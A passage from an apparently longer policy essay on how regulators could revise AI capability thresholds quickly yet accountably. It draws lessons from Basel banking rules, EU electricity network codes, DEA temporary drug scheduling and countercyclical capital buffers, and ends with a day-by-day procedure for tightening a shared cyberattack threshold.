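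Requiring consensus makes this worse because, once a lenient rule is in place, one regulator protecting its national champion can stop the others from tightening it. Consensus also protects the text of a strict rule, but a member can still enforce the rule weakly without the others' agreement.

The EU Code does not need consensus, but it is also hard to correct. A member of the European Parliament complained that the AI Act requires developers to keep information about energy use up to date, while the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies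 between guidelines on AI Act*. If the Commission is right, a concession in one clause will stand unless the Commission rejects the entire Code.

Young's work suggests that industry's wins are most vulnerable when companies disagree. A developer that sells access to closed models and one that publishes open models may want different thresholds, so each would have a reason to reopen a decision that favoured the other. Frequent revision would let them do so quickly. When all developers benefit from a loose threshold, none will ask for a correction, so campaigners or governments without a developer of their own would have to find the evidence and raise it.

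## Ways to make fast revision answerable

A campaigner or a small country that wants to challenge a weak threshold has to learn that it changed, see the reasons and find somebody with the power to reverse the change. Regulators usually make this possible by adding steps before a decision, which tends to slow revision. But some regulators let a rule take effect first and check it afterwards, and others agree in advance how a number will change. Regulators have tried these methods on bank capital, electricity and illegal drugs, so there is some record of how long each takes and how it fails.

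### Publishing drafts and inviting comments

Under notice and comment, a regulator publishes a draft, invites anyone to respond, and considers the responses before adopting a final version. The Basel Committee negotiated its 1988 Accord in private and then announced the result. It developed Basel II much more openly, and Barr and Miller (2006) argued in *Global Administrative Law* that the process could be a model for other international rule-makers.

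The Committee consulted on three full drafts. The first, in June 1999, drew more than 200 comments. The second, in January 2001, ran to 541 pages with its supporting documents and drew 259 comments. The third, in 2003, drew 187. The Committee also tested its proposals on data from more than 350 banks in over 40 countries and published the results.

The Committee did change its drafts. For example, it lowered the capital charge for loans to small businesses after the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, objected that the second draft would hurt those businesses. Barr and Miller could not tell whether public comments or bargaining among the members caused such changes. This one looks more like the result of bargaining, because the objection came from a head of government.

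Most comments came from large banks, and Barr and Miller found only one community group among the 259 responses to the second draft. American agencies consulted on the third draft at home in 2003, and also asked what position to take in the negotiations. More than 25 of the 125 responses came from community organisations. An AI network would probably hear from more people if its members consulted at home while it was still negotiating.

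Consultation still comes late. Lall argues that in Basel II it came too late for small banks to contest the early choice to let banks use their own models. Barr and Miller were more optimistic about what outsiders could do at that late stage, noting that American regulators postponed their own rules in 2005 after a study showed that Basel II would cut capital much more than expected. For an AI threshold, the equivalent early choice is who runs the tests, so regulators should consult on that before they draft a number.

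The Basel Committee's charter allows shorter comment periods in exceptional cases and requires consultation for standards but not for guidelines. Barr and Miller warned that if procedures become too demanding, negotiators may look for more informal ways to work. An AI network could avoid consultation on its test methods by putting them in guidelines and publishing only a short, stable threshold as a standard. Since the methods often determine which models cross the threshold, the public would then be commenting on the less important document.

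### Networks anchored in law

A legislature can also write a network into law, stating what it may decide, by when, and what happens if it fails. Eberlein and Newman (2008) called such networks "incorporated" in *Escaping the International Governance Dilemma*. They studied how the EU combined networks with formal institutions in fields such as data privacy and energy, whereas other scholars had treated networks as an alternative to those institutions. They argued that networks of regulators coordinated better because governments had delegated power both to independent national regulators and to the EU.

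An incorporated network partly answers Grant and Keohane's complaint that nobody can tell who gave an informal group its power. But the evidence that such networks work may not apply to AI thresholds. According to *Network governance and multi-level delegation*, the main argument for creating European networks in telecommunications, securities, energy and transport was that regulators had problems coordinating, and Verdier expects networks to do well on those problems anyway.

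Between 2015 and 2017 the European Commission required the EU's national energy regulators to agree unanimously on detailed electricity rules that grid operators would draft. If they missed the deadline, the decision passed to ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency, which needed the support of only two-thirds of the national regulators on its board. Of the six rules that Jevnaker, Taranger and colleagues studied in *De Facto Rule-Making Below the Level of Implementing Acts* (2024), the regulators agreed on two and left four to ACER.

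The regulators agreed within about three months on a single platform for auctioning long-term rights to use cross-border cables, largely because the operators already ran one. They also agreed on rules for exchanging data, after sending the operators' draft back twice. Jevnaker and colleagues think the regulators were partly trying to keep that decision away from ACER, so the deadline seems to have worked as a penalty default.

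In another case, the operators proposed on 17 November 2015 to split the joint German–Austrian electricity market. The Austrian regulator opposed the plan because it could raise costs in Austria. The regulators missed their May 2016 deadline, and ACER approved the split on 17 November 2016. An appeal followed. The Austrian regulator therefore delayed the decision by about six months but lacked the veto that a member of the Basel Committee has.

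The EU later made ACER the usual decision-maker for Europe-wide rules of this kind. The deadline led to decisions, but mostly by moving them out of the network. Jevnaker and colleagues also found that the regulators all disliked the operators' draft of one rule but lacked the expertise to rewrite it. AI regulators could easily end up in the same position if developers drafted the tests.

No body like ACER could impose an AI threshold on both the United States and the EU. Their legislatures could each write the same network, deadline and fallback into domestic law, but either could repeal its own provisions.

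### Provisional rules that expire

American drug law lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily place a substance in Schedule I, the strictest legal category, before making the full case for a permanent listing. The DEA can do this when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. It must give 30 days' notice but can skip the formal rulemaking that a permanent listing requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* explains that the DEA has to consider only three of the eight factors that apply to a permanent listing. The order lasts up to two years, plus one more if the DEA has begun permanent proceedings. Temporary orders are not subject to judicial review.

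This procedure can produce a numerical threshold quickly. On 1 July 2026 the DEA announced that it would temporarily control 7-OH, an opioid-like chemical from the kratom plant that American shops sell in pills and gummies. The limit for the plant itself was a concentration of 0.05%. The order could take effect from 5 August, five weeks after the announcement. Because a vendor had listed a related chemical for future sale, the DEA planned to control that too, although nobody appeared to be selling it yet. AI regulators could similarly cover close variants of a dangerous model before anyone releases them.

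Outsiders can still influence such an order. In 2016 the DEA announced a similar plan for 7-OH and withdrew it after receiving many comments, although the law did not require it to consult the public.

The expiry date is supposed to make the agency come back with better evidence. In one ordinary case, the DEA (2025) did so at the last minute. It proposed a permanent listing for the synthetic drug CUMYL-PEGACLONE on 11 December 2025, as the two-year temporary order was running out, and extended that order for another year.

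The expiry date on the fentanyl controls did not work as intended. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily controlled a whole class of thousands of substances related to fentanyl. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) suggests that the DEA could not list them permanently because nobody knew what many of them did. Congress extended the order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service, and made the controls permanent in July 2025. Elected politicians did at least have to vote each time, but few would have wanted to explain why they had let the controls lapse, so there was little doubt that they would extend them.

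AI regulators could avoid some of this by keeping provisional thresholds narrow enough that they can gather evidence on them before they expire. A threshold that covers any model able to carry out a particular kind of attack is easier to justify within six months than one that covers any model trained with more than a given amount of compute.

An expiry date on provisional thresholds protects much better against hasty loosening than against industry resistance to tightening. If a provisional threshold is stricter than the old one, developers only need to delay its confirmation until it lapses. If it is looser, they have to persuade regulators to confirm it, and the public gets the old protection back if they fail.

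### Thresholds that move by formula

Regulators can save time by agreeing once on how a number will change. Basel III's countercyclical buffer works roughly this way. It is extra capital that banks build up while lending is booming, so that they can absorb losses when the boom ends. The guide depends on the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far a country's ratio of private borrowing to national income is above its long-run trend:

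buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ (10 − 2)

The result, a percentage of risk-weighted assets, is zero for gaps of up to 2 percentage points and stays at 2.5% for gaps above 10. A gap of 6 gives 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25%, so a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital.

National authorities can depart from the guide but must explain their decisions. Anyone with the credit data can calculate the guide and ask why an authority chose a different buffer. Each authority sets its own buffer, so countries do not need a new agreement each time one changes.

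Authorities normally give banks up to a year's notice before raising the buffer, but they can cut it immediately. In December 2019 the Bank of England announced that the British buffer would rise from 1% to 2% a year later. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it cut the buffer to zero at once, so the increase never took effect. That makes sense for capital, which is useful only if banks can draw on it in a crisis, but for AI safeguards the urgent change would usually be a tightening.

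Mehta wants to adapt the buffer to the models that AI companies use internally. Safeguards such as network isolation, limits on tools and independent audits would tighten when the whole industry was advancing unusually fast and relax when it slowed. A Capability Surge Index would guide these changes, as the credit-to-GDP gap guides the buffer. Regulators would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten.

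The index mainly tracks how fast "effective compute-at-risk" is growing at the most important companies. To calculate it for each model, an evaluator multiplies training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model acts and one for how many users and systems it can affect. In Mehta's hypothetical example, an internal research agent trained with 3×10^26 operations scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, so its compute-at-risk is 3.15×10^25. The index also uses two faster-moving inputs, how often models cross capability thresholds that companies declared in advance and how quickly scores rise on standard tests of AI agents.

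If a company discloses little, evaluators use the high end of the plausible range for each score. In the example, those scores are 0.85 and 0.25, which raise the result to about 6.4×10^25 and put the model in the strictest of Mehta's illustrative tiers. The company could lower the result by disclosing more, which would help regulators who depend on companies for information.

The index has a serious weakness, however, because both scores are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. If every leading model became far more autonomous within a few months, the top model would still score 1, and the main input would rise only as fast as compute. The index would then depend on its other two inputs to reflect the change. This moving scale makes the scores a poor guide to how fast the frontier is advancing, though Mehta considers it an advantage because it keeps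 them current.

Mehta also gives no equivalent of Basel's 2, 10 and 2.5%. Until somebody chooses those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate what the index implies, so they cannot tell when a regulator has departed from it. Somebody would also have to decide what pace of progress counts as normal. If the baseline were the recent trend, years of steady but very rapid progress would count as calm.

A formula also needs data that everybody measures the same way. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for reporting AI incidents against ten real or partly constructed cases and concluded that a trigger works only if regulators have already agreed on definitions and somebody holds the necessary data. For instance, the EU's AI Act counts "serious harm to a person's health" as a reportable incident, but developers have no measurable test of seriousness.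 EU rules for computer failures at financial firms are easier to apply because they use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. Mehta accepts that the data for the AI index do not exist yet and proposes collecting them through a pilot.

For now, a formula could adjust how much testing or security a company needs, but it could not determine what kind of hacking ability is dangerous, which is the part of a capability threshold that people most need to argue about.

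### Testers whom developers do not choose

Whatever procedure regulators adopt, they need test results they can trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from participating companies and assign an auditor to each job. This would prevent developers from choosing lenient auditors, the main danger in Ball's system of private certifiers. The proposal is modeled partly on financial auditing, in which an independent board accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts.

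The proposal also responds to recent Supreme Court decisions that, in the Federation's view, have made federal agencies less independent of politicians. Its weak point is that the fees are opt-in, so a developer that expected bad results could stay out unless the law required it to take part.

For the classified American threshold, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, because nobody outside the NSA is now in a position to catch its director's mistakes. The agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already do classified work and do not depend on developers' money. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time. Outside experts could then check the NSA's judgement, but the public would still not see the threshold or the results.

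Independence is not enough if testers cannot get proper access to a model. Mehta illustrates this by weighting each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
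| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The total falls short of the 1,000 weighted hours that Mehta sets as an illustrative minimum, although the company's team alone did 1,200 hours before weighting. The weights are placeholders, but they show how little a national institute adds to the total if it gets 80 hours through a restricted interface.

Testing can take as little as a week or two, so it need not slow a revision much. But two competent teams may reach different results, so regulators should decide beforehand how to handle disagreements. They could copy OpenAI's rule for Astra and have duties begin when testers cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

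### One procedure, day by day

Suppose several countries share a capability threshold for cyberattacks, which a model crosses if it can break into well-defended systems without human help. Testers then discover a model that can't do this alone but lets an amateur do it with a few hints. The regulators want to tighten the threshold to cover that model.

Each country's legislature has already passed a law that lets its regulator apply a provisional threshold for up to 180 days. The procedure could then run like this:

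| Day | What happens | What outsiders can see or do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A tester or developer reports the result. Regulators open a review, and a clearinghouse assigns two accredited testers | Learn that a review has begun |
| 21 | The testers report to all the regulators | Nothing yet, because the details could help attackers |
| 28 | Two-thirds of the regulators adopt provisional wording | Read the wording, reasons, votes, dissents and a summary of the evidence |
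| 58 | The provisional threshold binds developers | Challenge it in court while it stays in force |
| 73 | Comments close, in the network and in each country | Read one another's comments |
| 94 | Regulators answer the comments and publish final wording | Lobby their legislators |
| 184 | The legislatures' time for a veto ends, and the final version replaces the provisional one | Hold legislators to account for their choice |
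| 238 | The provisional threshold lapses if nothing has replaced it | Ask why regulators failed to finish |

Most of the intervals come from existing practice. The 30 days before the threshold binds match the DEA's notice period, the 45 days for comments match Basel's period for technical amendments, and the 90 days for a veto roughly match the EU's procedure for delegated acts. If the regulators cannot reach a two-thirds majority on day 28, a body named in the law decides by day 35, and every later step happens a week later.

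A test result triggers the review, because waiting for harm would be too late. Gomez and colleagues criticise California's law because it counts even the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage.

Regulators should be able to use the fast route only to tighten the threshold. Loosening it would follow the same steps but would not take effect until day 184, after the comments and the veto period. This is the reverse of how the countercyclical buffer works, and it would have made the poorly justified increases in American export limits on computers harder to push through. Companies would object that a mistaken tightening could delay a harmless model for months. That is a real drawback, though the court challenge and the expiry date limit the harm.

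Day 58 is much sooner than the Basel Committee's median of 56 months from proposal to start date, but most of the Committee's revisions were long rulebooks and this is a change to one definition. The Committee's tightening of its conditions for stablecoins is a fairer comparison. That took about seven months from proposal to final text, compared with 66 days here from provisional to final wording. California could need two years. The American agencies wrote their classified framework in almost the same amount of time, but did not make it public.

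The 58 days leave out two delays. The first is the time to pass the enabling laws, which each country would have to do only once. California took almost nine months to enact SB 53, and a bill that let foreign regulators outvote a national one would probably take longer. The United States might refuse to pass one, in which case its regulator could take part in the testing, keep its own threshold and publish its reasons for the difference.

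The other delay, noticing the problem, would recur with every revision. Anthropic may have taken almost four months to recognise that a threshold had been crossed. If regulators took as long to notice that a threshold no longer fitted, the correction would bind developers nearly six months after the problem arose. By then, at the fastest rate METR measured in January, the length of task that models can complete would have almost quadrupled. Regulators would save more time by requiring developers to report surprising test results within days than by shortening the public comment period.
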